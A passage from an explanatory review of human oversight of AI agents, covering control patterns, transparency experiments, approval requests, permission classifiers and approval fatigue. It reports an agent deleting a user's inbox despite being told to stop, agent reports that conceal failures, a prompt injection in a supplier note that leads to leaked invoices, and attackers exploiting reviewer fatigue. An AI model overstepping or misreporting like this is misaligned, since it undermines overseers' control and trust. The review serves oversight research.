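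In mathematical terms, a machine under trivial monitoring computes a function that does not depend on the human, except that the human can stop it. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the machine consults the human, who serves as an oracle, once and then stops. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine may consult the oracle repeatedly. With the same human as oracle, a machine can solve more problems by Turing reduction than by many-one reduction. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction for high-stakes uses because it gives people more chances to contribute their values and catch mistakes before the final output.

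The paper acknowledges that its mathematics leaves out human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance are computationally equivalent to one choice among $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, options, but only the twenty questions are manageable for a person. The paper therefore also lists what can make such arrangements fail, including faulty AI, bad workflows, poor interfaces, tired people and unreasonable outside pressures.

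One example of failed monitoring is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but spent most of that time misclassifying her. It warned the human operator, who had been looking down, only 0.2 seconds before impact. The 2019 Notre-Dame fire involved an endpoint action, in which people had to check the alarm before calling the fire brigade. The alarm system reported "fire" without giving the exact location. The guard climbed to the wrong attic, and more than thirty minutes passed before anyone made the call. The employee had a real decision to make, but too little information and training to make it well.

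The same distinctions apply to AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A collaborator can edit the agent's work and take it over at any point, which is involved interaction. An observer can only read the logs and use an emergency off switch, which is trivial monitoring. An approver might be anywhere in between, depending on whether they can change the agent's proposals or only accept or reject them.

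However, the classification is a poor test of overall control, though a good one of real-time influence, because it counts only the answers people give during a run and not the instructions they gave before it. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, the driver who enters a destination has no input into the calculation. By the same reasoning, the Harpy has no human in the loop, however carefully its operator chose the target and the area.

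### Explainability against responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues also claim an "unavoidable" trade-off between explainability and clear responsibility. If a loan officer receives only a credit score and makes the final decision, it is clear who decided, but the officer has little idea how the machine reached the score. If the machine instead prompts the officer along the way to say whether the applicant's postcode is relevant and what could replace a missing credit history, the officer understands and shapes more of the process. But the officer's answers change what the machine does next, and the officer's own thinking changes in response to the questions. If the result is unfair, it may be very hard to tell whose contribution caused the unfairness.

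The tension is real, but the argument does not show that it is unavoidable, because it equates predicting what a process will do with explaining what it did. An oracle machine is deterministic, so an investigator with a record of the human's answers could replay the run, then change one answer to see what difference it made. AI agents are harder to replay because their outputs vary and the inboxes they work on change. No log can show how a question influenced the officer's thinking, either. Better records can reduce these problems but not remove them.

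Responsibility is also not always as clear as it looks when a human makes the final decision. Chiodo and colleagues report that the Uber operator bore all the criminal liability, although the accident investigation found a poor safety culture at the company. Having someone who is legally liable is not enough to meet the tracing condition, and Chiodo and colleagues warn against using the human as a scapegoat.

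### Teammate or tool?

In both involved interaction and the fifth pattern, the AI looks like a colleague, and researchers disagree about whether to treat it as one. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) argue in *Human control of AI systems* that control is better understood as the product of collaboration than as supervision by humans alone. They focus on systems built on foundation models, which are trained on vast datasets and can do many different tasks.

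Tsamados and colleagues' best argument is that supervisors of such systems cannot tell when to step in. Spotting abnormal behaviour requires knowing what is normal, but these models' outputs vary and their range of possible behaviour is almost unlimited. The models are also poor at recognising their own limits, so they may not ask for help when they need it. Under what the paper calls negative control, a person steps in only when something goes wrong, and is likely to do so late and ill-informed. Tsamados and colleagues favour positive control, in which the person contributes throughout, shaping the work and staying familiar with it.

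To divide control, the human and the AI need a shared understanding of the task and of each other's limits, channels for reporting changes, conventions that develop with practice, and commitments. Commitments make errors easier to see. If an email agent has committed to contacting twenty-eight customers, a twenty-ninth message is a sign that something is wrong.

The National Academies committee also defends the team metaphor but denies that it implies equal authority. Military teams, for example, have long included dogs without putting them in command. The committee thinks a human should be in charge because people are legally and morally accountable and perform better when they are engaged.

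The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best-known critic of the teammate metaphor. In *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) wants humans to steer AI and calls images of a human shaking a robot's hand archaic. He prefers terms such as "supertool", which make clear that the machine serves human goals. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that covers his work, links the teammate metaphor to ambiguous responsibility and the supertool to clear responsibility. This is the critics' strongest point. A machine cannot answer for its part of a job as a human colleague can, so nobody ends up holding the responsibility that people informally hand over to it.

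The Google study provides some evidence of this. Its agent had a friendly persona and could act without being asked. One participant compared it to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing." Another described a bystander effect in which the agent reacted to a request for help in a group chat and colleagues wrongly assumed that someone was dealing with it. These are individual accounts from 17 interviews at one company, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

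Still, Qadri and colleagues think "tool" is misleading too, because it suggests that a person starts every action and sets its limits. This agent filed bugs and messaged people on its own initiative. Even if it had been renamed, the nine people would still not have known which person's instructions took priority. Participants wanted the agent to earn its autonomy as a new employee does, by first doing small tasks well and then taking on larger ones.

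*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes a compromise modeled on the relationship between soldiers and the military dogs they handle. Handlers would treat the AI as a partner, learn its habits and take part in its repairs, while understanding that it is not really an agent. This balance may be hard to sustain. One participant in the Google study concluded that the AI "has a feeling" after it objected to public criticism.

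Much of the dispute disappears once the flow of information is separated from authority. Tsamados and colleagues argue well for frequent two-way communication, but their case doesn't require anyone to share authority with the AI or call it a colleague. Shneiderman has a good case for clear authority, and a machine can ask useful questions without threatening that authority. An email agent can therefore ask, suggest and object, provided that one named person decides and everyone else knows who that is. It is less certain that closer collaboration gives people more control. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies that found a severe lack of real-world testing, and they accept that supervision may become the main approach again if AI systems become more predictable.

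### Matching the pattern to the conditions

A single task may need several patterns of control. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) asked two naval experts to try two ways of controlling a fleet of uncrewed boats. In one, the system proposed tasks and the human selected among them. In the other, the system pursued goals and the human could override it after it had begun to act. Neither was better throughout, so the researchers combined them and tested the result with two more experts. In the combined design, the system gathers and interprets information largely by itself and carries out routine manoeuvres, but refers critical actions to a human first. The researchers warn that operators may lose track of who is in control.

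The design lets a critical action go ahead either when the human approves it or when a visible countdown runs out. In the second case, a busy or distracted operator authorises the action by doing nothing. That may be acceptable for a change of course, but it is a weak form of control over an escalation and deserves more concern than the paper gives it.

Van Diggelen and colleagues advise against moving to the later patterns without a compelling reason, because they need more sophisticated technology and make responsibility harder to assign. Reasons to move towards them include a need for fast action, poor communications, radio silence and large numbers of machines, while unpredictability and high risk favour real-time control. The table applies this reasoning to each pattern. Experiments are needed to test how well the patterns suit these situations, such as one that compared team designs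 for triage.

| Pattern | Speed | Connectivity | Predictability | Number of AI agents or robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Slow enough for one person to understand and respond | Continuous and reliable | Can be low, if the person sees changes in time | One, or a group that one person can control as a unit |
| Distributed real-time | Slow enough for people to consult each other | Continuous, both to the machine and among the people | Can be low, if the people share what they see | One complex system, or more than one person can follow |
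| Prior | Can be faster than human reactions | Not needed during the task | Must be high for the whole period, so a time limit helps | Can be large, if the same instructions suit them all |
| Goal-based | Can be faster than human reactions | Not needed during the task | Details may vary, but the person must foresee the likely situations and the machine's response | Can be large, if the person can also predict how they affect one another |
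| Human-machine teaming | Can be fast between consultations | Can be intermittent, but must work when the team needs to coordinate | Can be low, if the machine knows when to consult | Several, if they do not all need attention at once |

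## What the AI must report to the human

Real-time control and human-machine teaming both depend on what a person learns while the machine is working. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) blamed poor feedback for the industrial accidents that many people in the 1980s attributed to "overautomation", meaning that machines had taken over too much of the operators' work. He thought the machines worked well in normal conditions but gave operators too little information to cope with abnormal ones.

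### Norman's case for feedback

One of his examples comes from a report filed with NASA in 1987. An airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was dropping, even though all three engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and had the autopilot switched off. The aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, leaving the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been correcting for this without alerting the crew.

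In a sense the crew had the information all along, because the autopilot moved the real control wheel. But a slowly turning wheel is easy to miss. When Norman took part in an informal simulator re-run of the incident, the second officer also missed the wheel's movement, despite having read the accident report. A China Airlines crew came much closer to disaster in 1985. Their autopilot compensated for a slow loss of engine power until it reached its limit, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

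Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead. The flying would have been just as automatic from the captain's point of view, but the first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." Norman also describes a 1979 crash that involved no automation. The captain became incapacitated during the landing, and the first officer did not notice because this captain hardly ever answered callouts.

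The three selected cases and the thought experiment show that a system can hide a growing problem by handling it well, and that removing the automation would not necessarily help. They are not enough to estimate how many accidents better feedback would prevent.

Norman also explains that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. Adding alarms is a poor remedy, because each instrument sounds at its own fixed threshold and the crew gets many unreliable warnings. He wanted feedback to be continual but unobtrusive, like the conversation of a good cockpit crew. He wrote that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report unusual wheel movements, but nobody knew how to make a machine detect and report whatever went wrong next.

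Language models, AI systems that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of text, have removed part of that obstacle. An email agent built on one can comment in plain English on almost anything it comes across. It is still difficult to choose which comments deserve the worker's attention and to make sure they are true.

### Observability and predictability

A system is observable if a person can see what it is doing and how its state is changing, and predictable if the person can tell what it will do next. An email agent that logs every message it sends is observable to anyone who reads the log, but the worker may still not know how it will answer a customer who threatens to sue. A script that sends reminders every day at three o'clock is predictable, but if it keeps no record, nobody will know if it fails one day.

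Researchers often call both "transparency", a term with two nearly opposite meanings. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes "seeing-through" designs from "seeing-into" designs. A seeing-through design makes the machine seem to disappear, so that someone steering a distant robot feels present at the scene. A seeing-into design, which is the kind oversight needs, makes the machine's workings visible.

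*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Delft, distinguishes disclosing information (transparency) from clarifying it (explainability). For example, an email agent discloses information when it lists twelve customers as "excluded", but the worker can't judge the exclusion until the agent explains that all twelve already have refunds.

### Three levels of report

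*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known scheme for deciding what to disclose, a model of the same name developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. The model adapts the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating) to what a person needs to know about an agent. The table applies it to an invented case where the email agent is about to send refund offers.

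| Level | What the agent reports | Sample report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goal and proposed action | "28 refund offers are ready for customers who complained about late parcels. Sending starts at 3 p.m." |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account | "Company policy allows refunds for parcels more than five days late. Of the 40 customers who complained, 12 already have refunds according to the payment records, so the batch leaves them out." |
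| 3 | The outcome it projects, and how uncertain that is | "If all 28 accept, the refunds will cost £840. The carrier has no delivery date for 3 of the parcels, so these may not qualify. Nobody can recall the emails once they go out." |

With only the Level 1 report, the worker could stop the batch but would have no particular reason to. The Level 2 report lets them catch an outdated policy. The Level 3 report points to three customers worth checking before three o'clock.

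A person does not always need all three. In Chen and colleagues' model, the levels are different aspects of transparency, and someone short of time may decide well enough from the proposed action and its likely outcome. A worker who wrote the refund policy could probably skip the reasoning too. Because each addition takes time to read, Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with transparency unless good displays or ready-made calculations offset it. They did not expect trust to rise in every case, since people who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

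### What the experiments found

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested how useful it is for an agent to give reasons for its proposals. Sixty participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for threats. A software agent called RoboLeader proposed 18 route changes, six of which were wrong. Messages from a commander gave participants the information they needed to spot the wrong ones.

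Twenty participants saw only the proposals and accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong ones. Another twenty also saw the reason for each proposal and accepted 1.14. The remaining twenty saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, such as one hour or four, and accepted 2.65. Giving reasons cut the errors by almost two-thirds, but adding the information's age reversed most of that reduction.

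Wright and colleagues favored ambiguity over the extra reading as an explanation. Neither questionnaires nor eye-tracking showed a reliable difference in workload, and a participant who learned that a report was four hours old presumably had no good way to tell whether it was still accurate. The people who saw reasons without the reports' ages made the best decisions but gave RoboLeader the lowest ratings for trust and usability, so an interface that users like better does not necessarily help them catch errors.

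In a second experiment, participants received information about both the current and alternative routes. Access to the agent's reasons then made little difference to how often they accepted wrong proposals. Perhaps the reasons had been making up for facts that people could not see.

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency and found that it tended to help overall, mainly when people were judging an agent's proposals or supervising it with the power to step in. Workload rose in only two of the studies. But the evidence is uneven, since samples ranged from 10 to 176 people and 12 of the studies used participants with no expertise in the work being simulated.

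*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports experiments with licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room. The first displays showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned, along with other detailed feedback. Operators responded faster and reported less workload. In a later experiment, an agent ran much of the plant, and separate displays showed its past and current activities. These displays brought no clear benefit, and operators detected fewer deviations in the process. The tasks also differed, so placement may not be the whole explanation. Still, the results are a reason to put the email agent's note about a missing delivery date beside the draft it concerns rather than in a log on another screen.

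More transparency can also do harm. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 US Army aviators handled several simulated tasks at once, and a system took over some of the work when it estimated that they were overloaded. When displays showed the automation's state and rationale, the aviators had a higher workload and scored lower on understanding the situation and anticipating what came next, two abilities that transparency is supposed to support. Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays by default, with explanations on demand or in selected phases of a flight. This suits people who are already busy, but they will benefit from an explanation on demand only if they suspect they need it.

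Summaries of this research disagree. Chen, Barnes and colleagues report that performance in their simulations consistently improved as agents became more transparent. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, and an average over such different displays would be of limited use to a designer. In the convoy experiment alone, one addition was helpful and another was harmful. The effect seems to depend on whether the information helps a person decide about the case in front of them, and whether they have attention to spare for it. The National Academies committee notes that greater transparency helps only once a person is attending to the AI system, and nobody in the leaking airliner was looking at the wheel.

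The right report also depends on how the team works. In the simulations in Verhagen's thesis, the effects of transparency and explanations varied with how much the human and the agent depended on each other. The thesis's findings on morally sensitive decisions suggest that people take on more moral responsibility when an agent explains the possible consequences. Level 3 reports may therefore also help meet the tracing condition.

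### Getting to know the agent beforehand

A person can learn some of this before the work starts, when they have more time to read. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect decision aid for avoiding collisions at sea, in a simplified simulation. Telling them in the instructions which features of the situation the aid used made them follow its advice more and perform better.

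In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of introducing people to an agent. Each of 60 participants flew one simulated aircraft and gave commands to an agent flying another. Together they had to identify targets and weapons. Getting close enough to identify a weapon could damage an aircraft, but the agent's was sturdier. One group first read a six-page document based on a "model card", a standard description of an AI model, which covered the agent's decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another group flew a practice round with the agent. A control group learned only how to give the agent commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes each.

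Average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 points for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the control group. On a three-question quiz about what the agent would do, the first two groups scored about 1.85 and the control group 1.50, a difference that could easily be chance. But the groups used the agent differently. Both prepared groups were quicker to send it after the weapons, which made sense given its sturdier aircraft, and the control group began to catch up in later rounds.

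People learned different things from the two methods. Readers tended to keep themselves safe and give the agent all the risk, so their scores were steady but the largest bonuses were out of reach. Eight of them said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. People who had practised were more willing to let the agent set its own priorities, because they had already seen it do so when nothing was at stake. But they reported more effort and frustration, and less understanding of the agent's inner workings. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free experimentation.

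The interviews also suggest what to put in the document. Participants valued knowing how the agent chose its targets and what it did better than they did, but most found its exact formulas too complicated to use during play. For the email agent, a page would explain which messages it answers by itself and warn that it confuses returned parcels with late ones. The worker would then practice on old mail for an hour. Unlike the game's agent, which followed fixed rules, the email agent can change, so the worker may need a new page and more practice after each vendor update.

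### Can an agent's account of itself be believed?

In these experiments, researchers or engineers decided what the agent would disclose. RoboLeader's stated reasons were part of the simulation, and the game agent did follow the rules in its document. A language-model agent writes its own reports, so it can disclose too much or too little, and what it reports can be false.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an overseer would have to follow, including the agent's "chain of thought" (the reasoning it writes out as it works), the tools it selects, the inputs it gives them, its plans, its exchanges with other modules and the content it produces. This record, or trace, is long and dense, grows quickly, and is scattered across components that may change or disappear. Suppose the email agent handles 300 messages overnight, taking a dozen steps for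 each. At ten seconds a step, the worker would need ten hours to read the trace, and even then might not find out why the agent changed its plan halfway through.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Reading a plan is sensible, but an agent writes it before discovering most of what the task involves. The email agent may plan to check every delivery date, find that the carrier's website is down, and take the dates from the customers' complaints instead. The plan still looks careful, so the worker who approved it has no reason to suspect that the dates weren't checked.

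Agents may also call a tool that does not exist, give a real one the wrong inputs, or misreport what it returned, and later steps then build on the error. According to Mitchell and colleagues, Yin and colleagues found that efforts to improve models' reasoning make these tool errors worse.

An agent's explanation of an action is itself text generated by the model, and nothing guarantees that it describes the process that produced the action. Mitchell and colleagues cite work showing that written reasoning can fail to reflect what drove an agent's behaviour, and that agents' reports can conceal failures. Their position paper covers these findings only briefly, so it establishes that these problems occur but not how often they occur in an ordinary office.

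Stated reasons are still useful, though much less so when nobody can check them. The worker can check the claim "Twelve customers already have refunds" against the payment records, whether or not it was why the agent left those customers out. Participants in the convoy experiment could likewise compare RoboLeader's reasons with the commander's messages.

A simple calculation shows how much an outside check can add. Let $f$ be the share of jobs that go wrong, and $r$ the chance that a failed job still gets a report of success. If sound jobs always get such a report, the chance that a job reported as successful has actually failed is

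$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{reported success}) = \frac{fr}{fr + (1-f)}.$$

In an invented example, one job in ten fails and the agent reports success for 80% of its failures. About 8% of the jobs it reports as successful actually failed, compared with 10% of all jobs. If the worker relies instead on a check that passes 5% of failures, about 0.6% of the jobs that pass actually failed. A report of success is weak evidence if the agent would probably have written it after a failure too.

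The check has to draw on something the agent did not write. For the refund offers, this could be the mail server's list of sent messages, the company's payment ledger or the carrier's own tracking page. A second AI that reads only the agent's summary will miss whatever the summary leaves out, and tests that a coding agent wrote for its own code may be based on the same misunderstanding of the task as the code. Mitchell and colleagues say that keeping a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop". The captain of the leaking airliner made a similar check by sending someone to look at the wing.

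Outside records show what the agent did but rarely why. To test a stated reason, the worker can switch off sending, give the agent a copy of a complaint, and change the delivery record to show the parcel as only two days late. If the agent still drafts a refund offer, its report about following the five-day rule was wrong or incomplete. The tracking condition requires the same kind of evidence because it concerns what a system would do if the facts were different.

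## When the AI must ask before acting

A worker can test the email agent on a doctored complaint to see what it would do, but nobody can repeat that test for every message. The usual safeguard is an approval request, in which the agent pauses and asks a person to allow or refuse a proposed action.

Software outside the model has to enforce the requirement to ask before acting, because the model may not follow a written instruction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop.

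### From proposal to action

An enforced request goes through four steps:

1. The model proposes an action, such as sending 28 refund offers.
2. Permission software classes the action by risk, using fixed rules, a second AI model or both.
3. The software allows the action, blocks it, or shows it to a person who decides.
4. The software carries out a permitted action and returns the result to the model. After a refusal, the model may try something else.

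Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes detailed rules for when Claude Code, the company's programming agent, must ask before acting. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching files, run at once. So do edits inside the project folder, because the programmer can review them through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block them. Its quick first pass errs towards blocking, and only the actions it flags get a slower second check. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the programmer.

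The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision.

The action that runs must also be the one the person saw. If the agent adds a recipient after the worker clicks "allow", the approval should lapse and the software should check the action again.

### Three ways to decide

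Per-action approval requires a person to answer every request. They see specifics such as the actual recipient and amount, but their work grows with the number of actions. In automated review, a model settles most cases and passes the rest to the person, who may not know how it chose which to pass on. Standing permission rules let the person decide in advance which kinds of action the agent may always take, must ask about first, or must never take. Like any prior control, these rules depend heavily on how well the person foresaw the cases.

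Standing rules seem like a good compromise for people who can't spend all day answering requests. Yan tested them against the other two designs in August 2026, with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the person's private messages.

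One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For a second group, a model had already allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically. All three groups read the same plain descriptions of the actions.

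| Result | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Necessary actions nearly always went ahead in every group, so the people who blocked more overreach were not simply refusing everything. Standing rules cut the number of requests, but the time saved was too small to distinguish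 from chance.

The result is partly due to the rules participants wrote. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, which put off the decision until the action came up. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

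A cautious person might choose "ask" because a category contains both good and bad cases. For example, banning all spending would have stopped the airport ride. But neither of the two actions involving private information was necessary, so a "never" rule would have blocked both without any downside. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never", although they could not know when they wrote the rules that neither action would be necessary. Yan concludes that "ask" expresses a preference without committing the person to anything, so it is not a neutral middle option.

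Approving overreach is not always a failure of control. In the per-action group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of the offer. Yan measured overreach against the assigned task and recorded preferences separately. Some approvals are harder to defend as considered choices. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether an assistant should ever do certain things. Under standing rules, 56 requests concerned actions that the same person had said it should never take, and people approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but the experiment did not record any reasons.

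### What the experiment cannot explain

Yan compared three complete designs, which differ in who sets the limits, when they set them, and which requests appear. The experiment therefore cannot show that writing rules makes people more permissive.

Approval rates under standing rules and per-action approval are not fairly comparable. Under standing rules, people saw a request only if they had chosen "ask", so the approval rate leaves out those who banned a category and would probably have refused the requests. This selection could raise the rate without changing anyone's behaviour. But it cannot explain why more overreach actions went ahead under standing rules (60%) than under per-action approval (40%), because those figures count every overreach action, including those the rules settled automatically.

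Uneven recruitment is also unlikely to explain the gap between standing rules and per-action approval. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was 25 points among those assigned at random.

Tiredness does not fit the pattern either. The per-action group answered the most requests and approved the smallest share of overreach, while the automated-review group saw about as many requests as the standing-rules group and approved far fewer. Perhaps people who write standing rules feel they have already dealt with the danger, but testing this guess would require an experiment that varied one feature at a time. The simulation also involved no real money or messages.

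### Approval fatigue and the attention budget

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that comes from answering many approval requests. Eighteen requests are too few to cause it in most people, but an agent that works all day can produce hundreds. Approval fatigue can set in within a single session, whereas the loss of vigilance and skill from relying on automation can develop over months.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats attention as a budget that each request draws on. In this model, a reviewer who has already answered $\ell$ requests catches a dangerous action with probability

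$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With $C = 25$, the reviewer is perfect at first, catches half of the dangerous actions after 50 requests, and falls to the minimum of 20% after 65.

Turan applied this formula to 125 proposed actions of a programming agent, most of them chosen to be difficult, and varied how many a screening model referred to the reviewer. Dangerous actions ran without review if the model referred too few, and the tired reviewer approved them if it referred too many. With a capacity of 25, the best policy referred 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while referring everything let through 57%. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one harmful action among dozens of harmless ones.

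These results come from a formula, with no human subjects. Turan acknowledges that the advantage of asking less follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. In the model, a fresh reviewer also never makes a mistake, which is optimistic. The model is useful because it shows that even a request whose answer is obviously "yes" uses up attention that the reviewer may need for a later one.

A small example shows how large this cost can be. Suppose the email agent proposes 200 actions in a day, ten of them harmful, and the worker has enough attention for 20 careful reviews. After that, the worker approves everything. If the software shows $n$ requests in random order, at least 20 of them, and $h$ of these are harmful, the worker will catch on average

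$$h \times \frac{20}{n}.$$

Showing all 200 actions catches $10 \times 20/200 = 1$ harmful action. If a screening model ranks the actions by risk and its top 60 include nine of the harmful ones, showing those 60 catches $9 \times 20/60 = 3$. If its top 20 include seven, showing only those catches all seven, but the other three run unseen. Asking about all 200 looks strictest but catches the fewest harmful actions. Even a mediocre screen does better, since its top 20 need to contain only two harmful actions.

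The example underestimates the worker, because real people skim for requests that look risky instead of spending their attention on whatever comes first. It also makes the screen look better than it is if one of the three missed actions is a disaster. The software should block such actions outright or always refer them, whatever their rank.

### What people do in practice

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a fast agent. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete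 or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported, so they probably understate how careless people are.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. In a more informative controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

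Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue is the smaller part of the problem. More than four in five testers approved the command while they were still fresh, so fewer requests would not have helped them much. The testers worked in a temporary environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and programmers may take more care with their own projects. Anthropic was also testing a feature it wanted to promote. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss.

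*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public complaints about programming agents misusing files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request contained too little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Among the reports detailed enough to judge, 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent. People rarely complain publicly when nothing goes wrong, so these figures don't show how often agents misuse files.

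Programmers also write standing rules, but theirs tend to be too permissive, the opposite of the error in Yan's experiment. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allowed every program written in a given language, such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

Users who stop approving each action can still oversee the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users of Claude Code by experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The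 Decoder, a technology news site, described the same users as not intervening "much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the rate nearly doubles but remains low.

The figures do not show whether oversight gets better or worse. Someone who has stopped approving each action has more reason to interrupt, but may do so only after the damage is done. People who reach 750 sessions may also have already differed from other users. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their preference.

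The agent also pauses on its own. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions are useful, but they cannot replace enforced approval requests because they depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty.

### Saying what an action will do

The first remedy is to describe the consequences of an action instead of the command. This is hard because an action may be harmful only in light of earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient is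 approved and the file name is unremarkable.

Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them unsafe. With a conventional request, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. Adding the exact details of the command cut this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events cut it to 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts arranged around a statement of the consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and approved 24.2%.

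Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. It is unclear whether arranging them around the consequence helped, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could easily be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the log and the consequence statement worked equally badly. The statements must also be correct. In a separate test, the monitoring software that would generate them detected 89.2% of violations. A person who sees a reassuring summary of a violation it missed may be worse off than with no summary.

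Better requests also take more of the worker's attention. The typical decision took 33 seconds with the consequence statement and 16 with the conventional request. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests would take the worker nearly two hours, while 20 would take 11 minutes. Good descriptions are therefore practical only if the AI makes few requests.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

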